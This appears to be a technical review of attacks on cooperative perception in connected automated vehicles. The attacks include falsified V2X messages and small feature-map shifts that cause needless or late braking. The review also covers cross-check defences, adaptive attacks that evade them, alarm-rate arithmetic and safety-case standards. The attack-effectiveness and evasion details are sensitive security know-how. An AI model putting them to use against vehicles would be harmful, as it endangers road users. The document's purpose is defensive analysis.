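The "up to 50%" in the paper's abstract is the highest of these twelve results. The highest on real data is 11.1%, or five of 45 cases. This lower rate doesn't prove that real traffic is safer, because the attacker had to move the target farther in the real cases. Without an attack, the average closest predicted distance was about 7 m in the real cases and 4.6 m in the simulated ones. The 102 simulated cases are also not fully independent, since they all come from 13 scenarios.

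The transfer attack did better than the white-box attack on two of the three simulated networks. Zhang, Zhang and Mao attribute this to Trajectron++, which turns small errors in the observed positions into large errors in the predicted path. The ego vehicle's predictor can therefore matter more than the attacker's knowledge of it. A manufacturer should test the predictor it will install, and shouldn't assume that keeping the predictor's design secret will protect the vehicle.

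In one failed attack, the target was crossing the ego vehicle's path at about 90 degrees, and its predicted path led away from the ego vehicle despite the shift. In another, the prediction was wrong by 6.6 m on average but caused no danger because it curved away from the ego vehicle. In a third, the tracker removed almost all of the shift.

### Results in closed-loop simulation

Zhang, Zhang and Mao ran the attack in CARLA to find out whether false predictions change how a vehicle drives. The ego vehicle used AttFusion, a tracker, GRIP++ and adaptive cruise control, and received data from one other car, the attacker. The shifts again stayed within 0.5 m.

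The move-in attack caused needless braking in 9 of 12 runs on roads where the ego vehicle would otherwise have kept its speed. It lost 11.7 km/h on average, about half its speed, within a second. That is a mean deceleration of

(11.7 / 3.6) m/s / 1 s = 3.3 m/s²

which is firm, but well below the 8 m/s² of full braking. In the worst run, the ego vehicle slowed from at least 22 km/h to 6.5 km/h on an empty road. These figures measure braking and not rear-end collisions. To measure the collision risk, a tester would have to add a car close behind and repeat the runs at higher speeds.

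In the move-out attack, a stationary vehicle partly blocked the lane, and the attacker made it appear to be outside the lane. The ego vehicle braked late in 4 of 10 runs, with time to collision falling from 2.6 s to less than 1.5 s. At 22 km/h, a car covers 9.2 m in 1.5 s but needs only 5.4 m to stop if it reacts in 0.5 s and then brakes fully, so some of the late reactions could have ended safely. In the worst run, however, the ego vehicle was still travelling at 22 km/h with 0.1 s (about 0.6 m) left and could not stop in time. The paper shows collisions at 13.5 and 12.3 km/h.

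The planner and the timing of the attack prevented some of the harm. In one run, the attack failed because the false cut-in was so far ahead that the planner did not treat it as a vehicle to follow. In another, the attacker altered only every second frame, and the ego vehicle recognised the obstacle in an unaltered one. When Zhang, Zhang and Mao repeated runs in which the attack had caused braking, the vehicle did not brake on some of the roads, so each scenario needs more than one run.

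With so few runs, the percentages are very uncertain. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be 43% to 95% for 9 out of 12, and 12% to 74% for 4 out of 10. The results show that small shifts can cause dangerous driving in this system, but not how often they would on the road.

Several features of the set-up probably favoured the attacker. No honest third car was present to dilute the false data. The attacker also knew the detector, which is a reasonable assumption if all cars use the same one, but this knowledge is harder to get if a manufacturer protects its software well. The attack needs a suitable vehicle close to the ego vehicle, although 102 of the 120 simulated scenarios had one. The detectors were open-source research models, and commercial systems may contain unpublished defences. The ego vehicle had a separate tracker, predictor and planner,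 so the tests don't cover the single end-to-end networks that some newer driving systems use to turn sensor data into driving decisions.

### Closed-loop tests with standard messages

The best recent evidence on standard V2X messages is *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, by Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026). They simulated an hour of city traffic with 1,870 vehicles, of which 374 were attackers and 150 could change speed in response to messages. The 76 attacks falsified CAMs and event warnings (DENMs), but not the CPMs that the simulation also transmitted.

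In one recorded collision, a stationary car reported a speed of 46 m/s (166 km/h). The car behind interpreted this as the road ahead clearing, accelerated from almost zero and hit the stationary car two seconds later at 24 km/h. In another sequence, a stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating, and car A behind it began to move. Car A then reported its own movement, and car B started moving in response. Because car A's report was true, checking it would not have protected car B. Testers should therefore also record what happens to vehicles that never act on a false message themselves.

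Collision totals did not reflect these effects well. The run without an attack had 66 collisions. False speed data raised the total to 105, but the other attack runs ranged from 60 to 76. If collisions were independent, a total of 66 would vary by about eight from run to run through chance alone, so only the increase to 105 is clearly larger than chance variation. Gaber and colleagues used one traffic scenario and one set of random seeds, so the smaller differences cannot be interpreted. When they combined all the attacks, the total was again 66, even though seven of those collisions involved a car acting on false data. Encounters with a time to collision below 1.5 s rose from 794 to 859.

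The vehicles in these tests had very little protection. While a car was following a message-based command, Gaber and colleagues switched off the simulator's check that keeps the car from hitting the one ahead. A real car with working sensors would probably have avoided the stationary car. The experiment is therefore closer to testing a vehicle that relies on messages as its sole perception than one that uses them as hints.

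Gaber and colleagues also describe a 2024 simulation in which J. Zhang, Ben Jemaa and Nashashibi did falsify CPMs. It covered six attacks on reported positions and speeds, and false messages could make vehicles brake at intersections. It is unclear whether anyone has published an attack test on a production vehicle's cooperative perception or on a roadside unit in regular service.

A manufacturer can fill part of this gap with a hybrid test, which combines real and simulated elements. *Beyond Line of Sight* (2026) explores this approach for CPM-like messages at a roundabout, to validate cooperative perception in general. For an attack test, a real ego vehicle could drive past a parked van on a closed track while a test transmitter sends it validly signed CPMs. In one set of runs, the CPMs would report a pedestrian who isn't there. In another, they would report an empty pavement while a soft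 dummy moves out from behind the van.

The number of runs depends on the failure rate that the manufacturer wants to rule out. If n independent runs produce no failure, the highest failure rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 12 runs, p is 22%. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 runs without a failure for each combination of attack, speed and road layout that the manufacturer wants to cover. Simulation can supply most of these runs, provided the track tests confirm that the simulated vehicle brakes when the real one does.

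## Checking received data and choosing a safe response

In most of these tests, the ego vehicle accepted whatever it received. A cross-check compares received data with the ego vehicle's own sensor data, data from other senders or earlier data. Its detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of genuine data it wrongly flags. Nearly all cross-checks detect false data by its disagreement with something true, and they differ mainly in where they look for that disagreement.

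### Comparing maps of free and occupied space

CAD, short for collaborative anomaly detection, is the defence that Zhang and colleagues published with their attacks. Each vehicle draws a map from its own LiDAR points and broadcasts it:

1. The vehicle discards points on the ground and points that a stored map places off the road.
2. It groups the remaining points into clusters and draws an outline around each one. The area inside is occupied.
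3. It divides its surroundings into narrow sectors, like slices of a cake. In each sector, the area up to the nearest cluster is free.
4. Everything else is unknown, including the area behind a cluster and anything more than about 50 m away.

A map takes about 10 KB. It includes the motion of each object, so the ego vehicle can adjust all the maps to the same moment. CAD then makes two comparisons. The map comparison looks for areas that one vehicle marks as occupied and another marks as free. The ego vehicle keeps its own map wherever another vehicle contradicts it, marks all other disputed areas as unknown, and merges the rest. The box comparison then sets the detector's output against the merged map:

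suspected added object = area where a box overlaps free space

suspected removed object = occupied area that no box covers

Honest maps never match perfectly, so CAD ignores conflicts below a certain size.

Suppose the oncoming car in the street scene is hostile. It adds a false car, 4 m long and 2 m wide, just beyond the parked van. The ego vehicle's map marks the spot as unknown because the van blocks its view. An honest third car, waiting in a side street, can see 3 m of the false car's supposed length, and its laser pulses reach bare road there. The box therefore overlaps free space by

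3 m × 2 m = 6 m²

Zhang, Zhang and Mao give a threshold of about 2.7 m² for CAD, so the ego vehicle raises an alarm.

The third car's map exposes the attack even if the attacker also falsifies their own map. If the attacker marks the spot as occupied, the map comparison detects a conflict with the third car's map. If they leave it unknown, the third car's free area remains in the merged map and the box comparison detects the false car. Without the third car, there would be no alarm in either case.

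When one car reports an obstacle and another reports empty road, the alarm doesn't show which report is false. Zhang and colleagues suggest a majority vote, which works only if honest vehicles outnumber the attackers.

CAD is also less suitable for small objects. A pedestrian's bounding box measuring 0.6 m by 0.6 m covers only 0.36 m², so CAD would never detect a false pedestrian with a threshold of 2.7 m². Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more honest errors. In Zhang and colleagues' pedestrian tests, CAD detected 78.4% of added pedestrians and 38.2% of removed ones, with false alarm rates of 14.5% and 13.9% respectively.

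CPMs don't contain the maps that CAD uses. An ego vehicle could derive rough ones from the coverage data that CPMs can include, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

### What CAD's 91.5% means

According to the published paper's abstract, CAD detects 91.5% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 3%. This appears to contradict the paper's results table, which lists detection rates of about 80% for added objects and 40% for removed ones. The figures below come from that table.

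| Attack | Attacks flagged | All detection errors flagged | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added, early fusion | 83.8% | 80.9% | 2.0% |
| Removed, early fusion | 81.2% | 38.0% | 5.6% |
| Added, intermediate fusion | 83.4% | 80.1% | 2.0% |
| Removed, intermediate fusion | 83.6% | 42.5% | 2.2% |
| Added, late fusion | 80.8% | 84.8% | 2.7% |

The rates of about 40% cover every object that the detector missed anywhere in the frame, whether or not an attacker caused the miss. Most of these were ordinary misses beyond the range of the maps. CAD flagged 81 to 84% of the attacks.

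That is still below 91.5%, but it is a share of all attempts, including failed attacks that left nothing to find. Dividing the flagged attacks on early and intermediate fusion by the successful ones gives

(83.8 + 81.2 + 83.4 + 83.6) / (86.0 + 87.3 + 90.0 + 99.3) = 91.6%

Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the headline figure, but this is probably its basis. It is a reasonable measure of how well CAD performs against successful attacks under the test conditions.

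Those conditions were favourable because every target in the simulated scenarios was within 30 m of the ego vehicle, and honest vehicles' maps covered 95.6% of the area within that distance. Zhang and colleagues also chose the alarm thresholds that gave the best results on the test data. With timing errors between vehicles, the detection rate for all errors fell to about 60% for added objects and stayed near 40% for removed ones. Without the adjustment to a common moment, the rates were only 35% for added objects and 15% for removed ones.

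On the Mcity recordings, CAD raised an alarm at least 1.5 seconds before each collision or hard braking, which is barely enough time for a car at 50 km/h to stop.

### Looking for senders that agree

ROBOSAC merges the ego vehicle's data with data from a random group of senders and compares the resulting boxes with the ego vehicle's own detections. If they agree well enough, it accepts the group. Otherwise, it tries another. When k of n senders are hostile, a random group of s senders is entirely honest with probability

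C(n − k, s) / C(n, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For groups of two from five senders, this is 60% with one attacker and 30% with two. If the ego vehicle picks each group independently, it needs 6 attempts with one attacker, or 13 with two, to be 99% sure of trying an honest group. Each attempt means merging the data and running the detector's last layers again.

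Honest senders are supposed to add objects that the ego vehicle can't see, so ROBOSAC's comparison has to tolerate some disagreement, and a single false object can pass. Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception*, found that ROBOSAC caught every attack on the whole scene, but only 12.0% of added objects and 14.2% of removed objects in targeted attacks.

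ROBOSAC also assumes that the ego vehicle's own data are sound. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *All Vehicles Can Lie*, drop this assumption and use the previous frame as the reference. Their method, pseudo-random Bayesian inference, splits all vehicles into two groups in each frame, including the ego vehicle. It merges each group's feature maps and compares the resulting boxes with those from the last frame it accepted:

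similarity = matched boxes / (boxes now + boxes before − matched boxes)

The similarity averages about 0.8 for honest data and rarely exceeds 0.3 under attack. If a group passes, every vehicle in it gets a point. The overall pass rate then gives an estimate of the number of attackers:

attackers ≈ log₂(1 / pass rate)

A pass rate of one half suggests one attacker, and a quarter suggests two. The vehicles with the fewest points become suspects, and the method puts them in a separate group in later frames. It averages about 2.5 checks per frame, regardless of how many vehicles take part, and restored detection precision to between 79.4% and 86.9% of its level before the attack.

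This method is useful when most senders may be hostile, but it depends on the first frame being correct and the same vehicles attacking throughout. It can also be slow. In a test of random splitting with five vehicles, the pass rate took 21 to 40 frames to settle. At ten frames a second, 40 frames take 4 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels 56 m in that time. Until the rate settles, the method uses data only from vehicles that have passed at least once.

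The similarity score drops when an attack changes much of the scene, but one false object barely affects it. If the last frame had 20 boxes and an attacker adds one false car, the score is 20/(21 + 20 − 20), or about 0.95, which is higher than the score for typical honest data. The method would probably miss a single false pedestrian, whoever sent it.

### Comparing feature maps

With intermediate fusion, the ego vehicle can inspect the feature maps it receives. MADE merges the maps with and without a particular sender's map and takes the difference as that sender's contribution. It passes this difference through a small network trained to reproduce honest contributions and treats a large reconstruction error as suspicious. MADE also compares the boxes detected with and without the sender. It assumes that honest contributions on the road resemble those in its training data.

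LUCIA measures the distance between two senders' maps by adding up the absolute differences between their numbers. It gives less weight to a sender whose map is far from the others, so it limits the damage as well as detecting the attack.

Both methods work poorly when an attack changes only a small part of the map. The maps in the tests by Zhang, Zhang and Mao had about 140,000 cells, and shifting one car changed as few as 50. Suppose honest maps differ by 1 unit per cell on average and the attack raises the difference to 10 units in 50 cells. The total difference then rises from 140,000 to 140,450 units, or 0.3%, which is easy to miss among ordinary differences. In the tests, LUCIA's average trust score fell only from 0.509 to 0.494 under attack.

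Zhang, Zhang and Mao designed PoseGuard to avoid this dilution by looking only at objects that matter for driving. It works in three steps:

1. **Select.** PoseGuard moves each box slightly, for example by 0.5 m, and checks whether this could change the ego vehicle's driving. If not, it ignores the object.
2. **Compare with the vehicle's own sensors.** If the merged data and the ego vehicle's own data give nearly the same box, PoseGuard accepts it.
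3. **Inspect the features.** Otherwise, PoseGuard cuts out the part of each sender's feature map around the object and measures the distances between these pieces. A distance above the level that 95% of clean cases stay below raises an alarm.

PoseGuard takes less than 5 ms per frame on a server. Its success depends on the attacker amplifying the false features, which is usually necessary to overrule honest senders and makes the features stand out in a small piece of the map. The paper says that PoseGuard scales every piece to the same overall strength, which would remove much of that signal, but elsewhere it calls the comparison "raw", so anyone who wants to use PoseGuard should check the published code.

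Comparing received data with the vehicle's own sensor data can't confirm a pedestrian behind a van, because the ego vehicle has no detection box of its own there. Every hidden pedestrian, real or false, therefore goes on to the feature inspection.

### Keeping a record of each sender

MATE works on object lists and tracks, which makes it more relevant to CPMs. As Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, MATE works out which objects each sender should be able to see, compares them with what it reports, and updates a probability that the sender is trustworthy. A simplified version of such a score is

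trust = (confirmed reports + 1) / (confirmed reports + contradicted reports + 2)

A sender with 98 confirmed reports has a trust of 0.99, and one contradicted report lowers it only to 0.98. A long record exposes senders that often lie, but an attacker can therefore behave well for days and then report one pedestrian who isn't there, with little loss of trust. An attacker can also start a new record by switching to another pseudonym certificate. With a shorter record, trust responds faster to false reports, but honest mistakes also lower it more. Using MATE's default window of ten frames and five tracks, Liu and colleagues found that deleting one object from an honest car's detections lowered the car's trust below the alarm threshold in 98.31% of cases.

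The choice of check depends first on what the senders transmit.

| Check | Data it needs | When it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| CAD | LiDAR maps from each sender | no honest vehicle sees the place, or the error is small |
| ROBOSAC | data that the ego vehicle can merge in different groups | the attack changes only one object |
| Pseudo-random Bayesian inference | feature maps from several frames | the attack changes only one object, or the first frame is false |
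| MADE and LUCIA | feature maps | the attack changes a small part of the map |
| MATE | object lists and tracks | the sender has a good record, or honest views differ |
| PoseGuard | feature maps | the false features have normal strength |

### Results against small shifts

CAD has little chance of noticing the shifts of up to 0.5 m per frame that Zhang, Zhang and Mao tested in 2026. Even if an attacker moves a car 2 m wide forward by a full metre, the false box extends only 2 m² beyond the car, less than the 2.7 m² threshold. (The paper also gives a threshold of 1.7 m² in its appendix, which would make CAD somewhat more sensitive.)

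The table shows detection rates for the attack with white-box access, with every check set to a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Fusion network and data | CAD | LUCIA | MADE | PoseGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion, simulated | 11.0% | 5.3% | 6.8% | 80.0% |
| V2VNet, simulated | 8.1% | 8.2% | 7.3% | 57.6% |
| CoBEVT, simulated | 5.0% | 4.8% | 7.0% | 77.0% |
| AttFusion, real | 5.5% | 4.4% | 5.5% | 48.9% |

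LUCIA and MADE were almost useless here, because a check that raised alarms at random would also detect 5% of attacks. CAD detected 5 to 13% across all three levels of attacker access. PoseGuard detected 58 to 84% in simulated data and about half in real data.

These PoseGuard figures are probably optimistic, because Zhang, Zhang and Mao applied only the feature inspection and assumed that PoseGuard had already selected the right object. PoseGuard also flagged all 22 closed-loop runs under attack, but this result means little without the number of alarms in comparable honest runs. If each frame has a 5% chance of a false alarm and frames are independent, an honest run of 100 frames has a 99.4% chance of at least one alarm.

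PoseGuard detected 96 to 99% of larger shifts (0.5 to 2 m) in simulated data and 80.5% in real data. CAD detected 47 to 73% in simulated data and 21.5% in real data.

### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who knows about PoseGuard can leave the false features at normal strength. PoseGuard then detected only 9 to 15% of the larger shifts. The attack also became less effective, but the change would still benefit an attacker who needs to avoid detection. On real data, the attack's success rate fell from 76.0% to 58.0%, while PoseGuard's detection rate fell from 80.5% to 9.0%.

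Tao and colleagues tested an adaptive attack against CAD and other checks. Their method, MVIG, uses the data that vehicles exchange to learn where and when honest vehicles are least likely to contradict a false object. CAD's maps are especially useful to the attacker because they show which areas no vehicle can see. The table gives CAD's detection rates on Zhang and colleagues' simulated scenarios.

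| Attack | Object added | Object removed |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier targeted attack | 83.5% | 90.1% |
| MVIG | 32.0% | 78.2% |

Removed objects remained easier to detect than added ones because the attacker can choose where to add an object but can remove only one that exists. CAD detected 40.2% of added objects when the attacker could choose a place within an area 15 m across, but only 14.8% when the area was 50 m across. ROBOSAC's results hardly changed because it already missed most targeted attacks.

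When the attack on CAD continued for three more frames, the detection rate for added objects rose from 32.0% to 63.2%. A planner that waits for an object to persist before braking hard therefore gives CAD more chances to detect a false one. The ego vehicle can also use the maps as the attacker does, to find places that only one sender can see, and give less weight to objects there.

### Making a check distrust an honest sender

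Checks that look for disagreement between vehicles can flag the wrong one. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this with TrustFlip, an attack that needs no V2X equipment and no access to any vehicle's software. The attacker puts a specially shaped object on the road, which the detector recognises from some directions but not others. When one honest car fails to report the object and the others report it, the check wrongly flags that car as sending false data.

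In simulated and real datasets, the checks flagged or suppressed the targeted honest car in up to 87.76% of scenarios. CAD, MADE and MATE were the most vulnerable. LUCIA mostly resisted because it barely reacts to a single object, which is also why it missed small shifts. Checks that are more sensitive to false data therefore tend to be easier to turn against honest senders.

The attacker must know the detector and the check in detail to design the object. Liu and colleagues confirmed with a real LiDAR that full-size prototypes look different from different sides. However, all the vehicles in that test were stationary, and the researchers measured the effect on trust scores using the datasets instead.

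When Liu and colleagues excluded one honest car from every frame, detection accuracy fell by 4.8 to 10.6 AP points. These averages don't show how serious the loss is in the worst case, when the excluded car is the only one that can see a pedestrian.

Liu and colleagues propose that each car also run the check on its own detections and mark any region with suspicious results as uncertain. Receivers then leave that region out of both the trust score and the merged data. This reduced the attack's success by 35 to 100%. A hostile sender can't use the mark to protect a false object, because receivers would discard the object too. But it could mark the area around a real pedestrian to avoid reporting the pedestrian without losing trust.

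### A place that only one sender can see

In the street scene, only the oncoming car can see behind the van. If it reports a pedestrian there, either the pedestrian is real, or the pavement is empty and the report is deliberately false. A careful attacker can make the false message identical to the true one. The ego vehicle's own LiDAR data are also the same in both cases, so no check that uses only these data can tell the two cases apart.

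The same applies if the car reports that nobody is there. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit for CAD, which finds no conflict unless an honest vehicle observes the location. Additional observers help only if they are independent, so several certificates held by one attacker don't count as separate observers.

Cross-checks between vehicles are of limited value where sharing is most useful, because an object that several vehicles can see is often visible to the ego vehicle too. When only one vehicle reports a hidden pedestrian, that vehicle's good record makes the report more likely to be true, but it can't rule out a first attack or a new sensor fault. The ego vehicle therefore needs a response that is acceptable whether or not the pedestrian exists.

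### What a 5% false alarm rate means on the road

Research papers often set checks to a false alarm rate of 5% so that they can compare detection rates. On the road, at ten frames a second, this means

10 × 0.05 = 0.5 alarms per second

or one alarm every two seconds for each object that the vehicle checks. For PoseGuard, the 5% applies to the feature inspection alone. The two earlier steps skip many objects, so the complete system should raise fewer alarms, but Zhang, Zhang and Mao don't report how many.

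Suppose each frame has an independent 5% chance of triggering an alarm, and the ego vehicle ignores all shared data for five seconds, or 50 frames, after each alarm. It would use shared data only if the previous 50 frames were free of alarms, which has a probability of 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. It would rely only on its own sensors the other 92% of the time.

Even a check that is very good at finding attacks would raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. If one object report in a million is false, a check that detects 80% of false reports and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones would flag 0.8 false reports and about 50,000 honest ones per million. Only about one alarm in 62,500 would be due to an attack, so a severe response to every alarm would do far more harm than the attacks.

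The simplest remedy is to require alarms in three consecutive frames. If frames were independent, the false alarms would fall to

0.05³ × 36,000 frames = 4.5 per hour

for each object. However, the detection rate would fall too. A check that detects 58% of attacks in single frames would flag three in a row only

0.58³ = 20%

of the time. A rate of 80% would become 51%. Accepting any three alarms in five frames would raise the 58% check to 65% for an attack that lasts all five frames, but false alarms would be at least six times as frequent. Waiting for two more frames also costs 0.2 s, or 2.8 m at 50 km/h.

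However, successive frames aren't independent. A misaligned sensor repeats its error, and a vehicle that has an unusual shape or is partly hidden by a tree looks much the same from one frame to the next. A 5% false-alarm rate produces 1,800 flagged frames an hour. If these came in unbroken blocks of 20, requiring three flagged frames in a row would shorten each alarm by two frames but remove none of them. There would still be 90 false alarms an hour, instead of the 4.5 expected if frames were independent.

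Dependence between frames can help detection for the same reason. If an attack that stands out in one frame usually stands out in the next, the detection rate could stay close to 58% instead of falling to 20%. The attacker may prevent this by varying the false data or by pausing, as the closed-loop attack did when it altered only every second frame.

A manufacturer therefore can't calculate the alarm rate on the road from a rate per frame. It has to run the check on many hours of continuous driving with honest senders and count separate alarms per hour, including in rain, in heavy traffic and with older senders. Even at 4.5 false alarms an hour, a thousand vehicles that each drove ten hours a day would raise 45,000 a day if each checked only one object.

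### Choosing a response to an alarm

Research on cross-checks offers little guidance on what the vehicle should do after an alarm. Zhang, Zhang and Mao leave recovery to future work, and Zhang and colleagues note that CAD detects conflicts but may not resolve them. The table compares four possible responses.

| Response | If the data are false | If the data are honest |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the sender | removes the false object and anything else it sends | loses real objects that only this sender can see |
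| Use own sensors only | removes all errors in shared data | loses every hidden object |
| Slow gently | costs a little time | costs a little time and keeps a margin for a real object |
| Stop | obstructs the road and may cause a rear-end collision | does the same unless the object is real |

Dropping a sender is reasonable when the ego vehicle's own sensors have clearly contradicted its data several times. When two senders disagree with each other, the ego vehicle may drop the honest one, a weakness that TrustFlip exploits. It is usually better to limit the response to the disputed area, as CAD does by marking it as unknown, and keep the rest of the sender's data. The ego vehicle can still report the sender, but any revocation will come too late for the current encounter.

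Using only the vehicle's own sensors sounds safe, but it depends on the speed at the time. To be ready for a pedestrian who becomes visible at 15 m, a car at 50 km/h first has to slow to 12 m/s (43 km/h), which at 2 m/s² takes

(13.9² − 12²) / (2 × 2) = 12.3 m

With half a second added for reaction time, the alarm must come at least 34 m before the place where the pedestrian might be. If it comes at 25 m, the car must brake at about 8 m/s², which is full braking, to slow down in time. An alarm alone can therefore force hard braking in a vehicle that relies on shared data to keep its speed. A vehicle that always drives within the range of its own sensors can ignore the shared data at any time.

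If the vehicle merges feature maps, this fallback also needs the separate detector for the vehicle's own data. Removing only the false object from the merged list isn't enough, because the same sender may have moved or hidden other objects.

Slowing gently is the best default for a disputed object that the vehicle's own sensors can't yet detect. It barely affects the car behind and gives the sensors time to confirm the object or rule it out. Slowing for 45 false alarms over a ten-hour day would still annoy passengers, so the vehicle should slow only when the disputed object could affect its path.

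Stopping makes sense when the vehicle has no other usable perception. In an automated car park, for example, a slow car can stop almost at once and wait for an operator. On a public road, an ego vehicle with its own working sensors should rarely stop just because shared data are in doubt. Otherwise, an attacker could block the road with even a crude false object, as long as it set off the alarm.

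### Testing the rule that shared data may only add caution

All of this supports treating shared data as a hint, which may make the vehicle more cautious but never less cautious. The table applies this rule to four kinds of false data at 50 km/h, assuming the vehicle has a separate detector for its own sensors.

| False data | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian behind the van removed | holds its speed and may hit the pedestrian at 29 km/h | slows for the van anyway and can stop |
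| Visible obstacle shifted out of the lane | may brake too late | keeps its own box and brakes on time |
| Visible car shifted into the lane | brakes needlessly | may still brake needlessly |
| False pedestrian added behind the van | brakes needlessly | still slows needlessly |

The rule works well without an alarm against removed objects and shifts that hide danger. It doesn't prevent needless braking, because a false object always looks like a reason for more caution. If the ego vehicle's sensors have a clear view of a car, it can use its own box for that car instead of the received one. This would prevent most of the false cut-ins in the closed-loop tests. The ego vehicle can't do the same for a pedestrian hidden behind the van.

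The remaining harm depends on how strongly the vehicle is allowed to respond. A braking limit of 2 m/s² protects the car behind, but a false pedestrian that stays in place could still stop the ego vehicle after about 7 seconds. The designers can add a minimum speed below which shared data alone can't slow the vehicle. Suppose this speed is 40 km/h and another car reports a pedestrian 40 m ahead of the ego vehicle. After reacting, the ego vehicle slows to 40 km/h by the time it is about 16 m away. If the pedestrian is real and the vehicle's own sensors detect them at 15 m, it stops 1.7 m short. If the pedestrian is false, the vehicle passes the van at 40 km/h and has lost less than a second.

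These limits make sharing less useful when a report arrives late. The vehicle could brake harder when several independent senders confirm the pedestrian, but this gives an attacker with several certificates a reason to pose as several senders.

The rule must also cover the cross-check. If a cross-check alarm makes the ego vehicle discard a report of a pedestrian, the vehicle becomes less cautious, and an attacker who can trigger the alarm can hide a real person. An alarm about an unseen object should therefore reduce the permitted response from hard braking to gentle slowing, and only a clear view from the vehicle's own sensors should cancel the slowing.

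## Arguing that the whole system is safe

A manufacturer that limits how its cars respond to shared data still has to show others that the limits work. It does this with a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

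Suppose a roadside unit with a LiDAR stands opposite the parked van, in place of the oncoming car. An automated car passes parked vans at 43 km/h, which lets it stop within 15 m. If the unit reports a pedestrian behind the van, the car slows to no less than 30 km/h, at no more than 2 m/s². It brakes fully only when its own sensors detect someone.

The report helps if the pedestrian steps out later than the designers assumed, for example when the car is only 9 m away. At 43 km/h the car would hit them at 35 km/h. At 30 km/h it needs 8.5 m to stop, so it just avoids them. To slow down in time, the car must receive the report at a distance of at least

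12 × 0.5 + (12² − 8.33²)/(2 × 2) + 9 = 34 m

where 12 and 8.33 are the two speeds in m/s and 0.5 s is the reaction time.

### The claims and the doubts about them

The top claim might be: "On the approved routes, the car's response to pedestrians reported by roadside units creates no unreasonable risk, whether the reports are true, false, late or missing." Four subclaims support it.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Strongest doubt |
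|---|---|---|
| Shared data are accurate enough | tests of each unit with dummies at surveyed positions, in rain, fog and darkness | the unit may have got worse since the test |
| False data are caught or harmless | cross-check results, and runs with false reports and a car close behind | often only the unit can see the place, so no check can catch a false report |
| Loss of data is tolerated | runs in which testers cut, delay or thin out the messages | the car may treat a blind unit's empty list as an empty pavement |
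| Changes are controlled | version records, repeat tests and monitoring in service | the unit's operator may change something without telling the car maker |

"Accurate enough" must be defined with numbers derived from the driving task. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, derived such numbers for a camera system that detects stop signs, starting from how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable and how much distance a car needs to stop comfortably. In that example, the detector must find a stop sign within 80 m in 95% of frames and place it within 1.2 m of its true position. A roadside unit might similarly have to detect a pedestrian at the kerb in 95% of frames, place them within 0.5 m of their true position, and report them early enough for the message to reach the car while it is still 34 m away.

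Hawkins then combined missed, false and misplaced signs into one requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. A single score makes it easier to choose between networks, but a roadside unit could reach 0.90 and still miss everyone at one badly lit kerb. The safety case should therefore set a separate limit for each type of error. It should also state the conditions in which the evidence no longer applies. The network in Hawkins's example reached 0.90 only up to a certain level of simulated haze, and a roadside LiDAR will have a similar limit in fog.

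For false data, most of the argument has to rest on showing that the data does little harm, because a cross-check can't expose a false report when no other source can see the same area. A vehicle that slows gently for a pedestrian who isn't there does little harm, but only if the limit on its braking always works. The manufacturer should therefore enforce that limit in software that is separate from the planner and doesn't use received data. Testers should also look for situations where even gentle slowing is dangerous, such as on ice.

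Loss of data is simpler to test, but mistakes in the requirements can survive a formal analysis. In *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System*, Pandey, Stevens and Liu (2026) require delivery vans under infrastructure control to stop if messages are more than 3 seconds late. They calculate that a van at 15 mph covers 10 m in that time, which is the range of its own sensors. But 15 mph is 6.7 m/s, so the van would cover 20 m. Full braking from that speed takes another 2.8 m, so the time limit should be about 1 second. In the street scene, if the unit stops sending data after reporting a pedestrian, the car should also stay at 30 km/h until it has passed the van.

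Cars in service can help detect changes by comparing the unit's reports with the pedestrians their own sensors detect. Suppose the unit normally misses 1% of pedestrians, and a software update raises this to 5%. If the manufacturer investigates whenever it finds four or more misses in 100 independent comparisons, each batch of 100 has a 74% chance of revealing the change. If nothing had changed, about 2% of batches would still trigger an investigation. However, the comparison works only where both the car and the unit have a clear view, so it would not reveal a new blind spot behind the van.

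### What the standards require

The third edition of UL 4600, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers safety cases for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It applies to an "item", which can be more than the vehicle. The assessment includes infrastructure and support services if they materially affect safety. The manufacturer therefore can't leave the roadside unit out of the safety case just because someone else owns it.

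UL 4600 covers foreseeable misuse and physical attacks, such as damage to a sensor. It leaves most of information security to other standards, but requires a security plan and lists some points specific to autonomous vehicles. The standard therefore clearly applies to someone covering the unit's LiDAR, but not to the details of protecting the unit's signing key. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by a principal contributor, an independent assessor must review the safety case but may work for the manufacturer. The assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. Such an audit could confirm that every claim has evidence without establishing that the unit can see the kerb.

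ISO/TS 5083 is a broader specification for designing and testing automated driving systems. The first edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), has separate sections on assumptions about things outside the driving system and on confirming them. Here, those assumptions would include the unit's range, delay and calibration. Other sections cover criteria for acceptable risk, monitoring in the field, cybersecurity monitoring and changes during operation. A revision began in December 2025, according to the entry *Road vehicles* in the project list of DIN, the German standards body.

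ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI in road vehicles, including interactions with AI outside the vehicle. It gives object detection by external elements as an example of a direct effect on safety. It doesn't cover the development of those elements, but their developers can use it as a reference if they have no guidance of their own. ISO lists the 2024 edition as due for revision, and in March 2026 it abandoned a proposal for a second part on general requirements.

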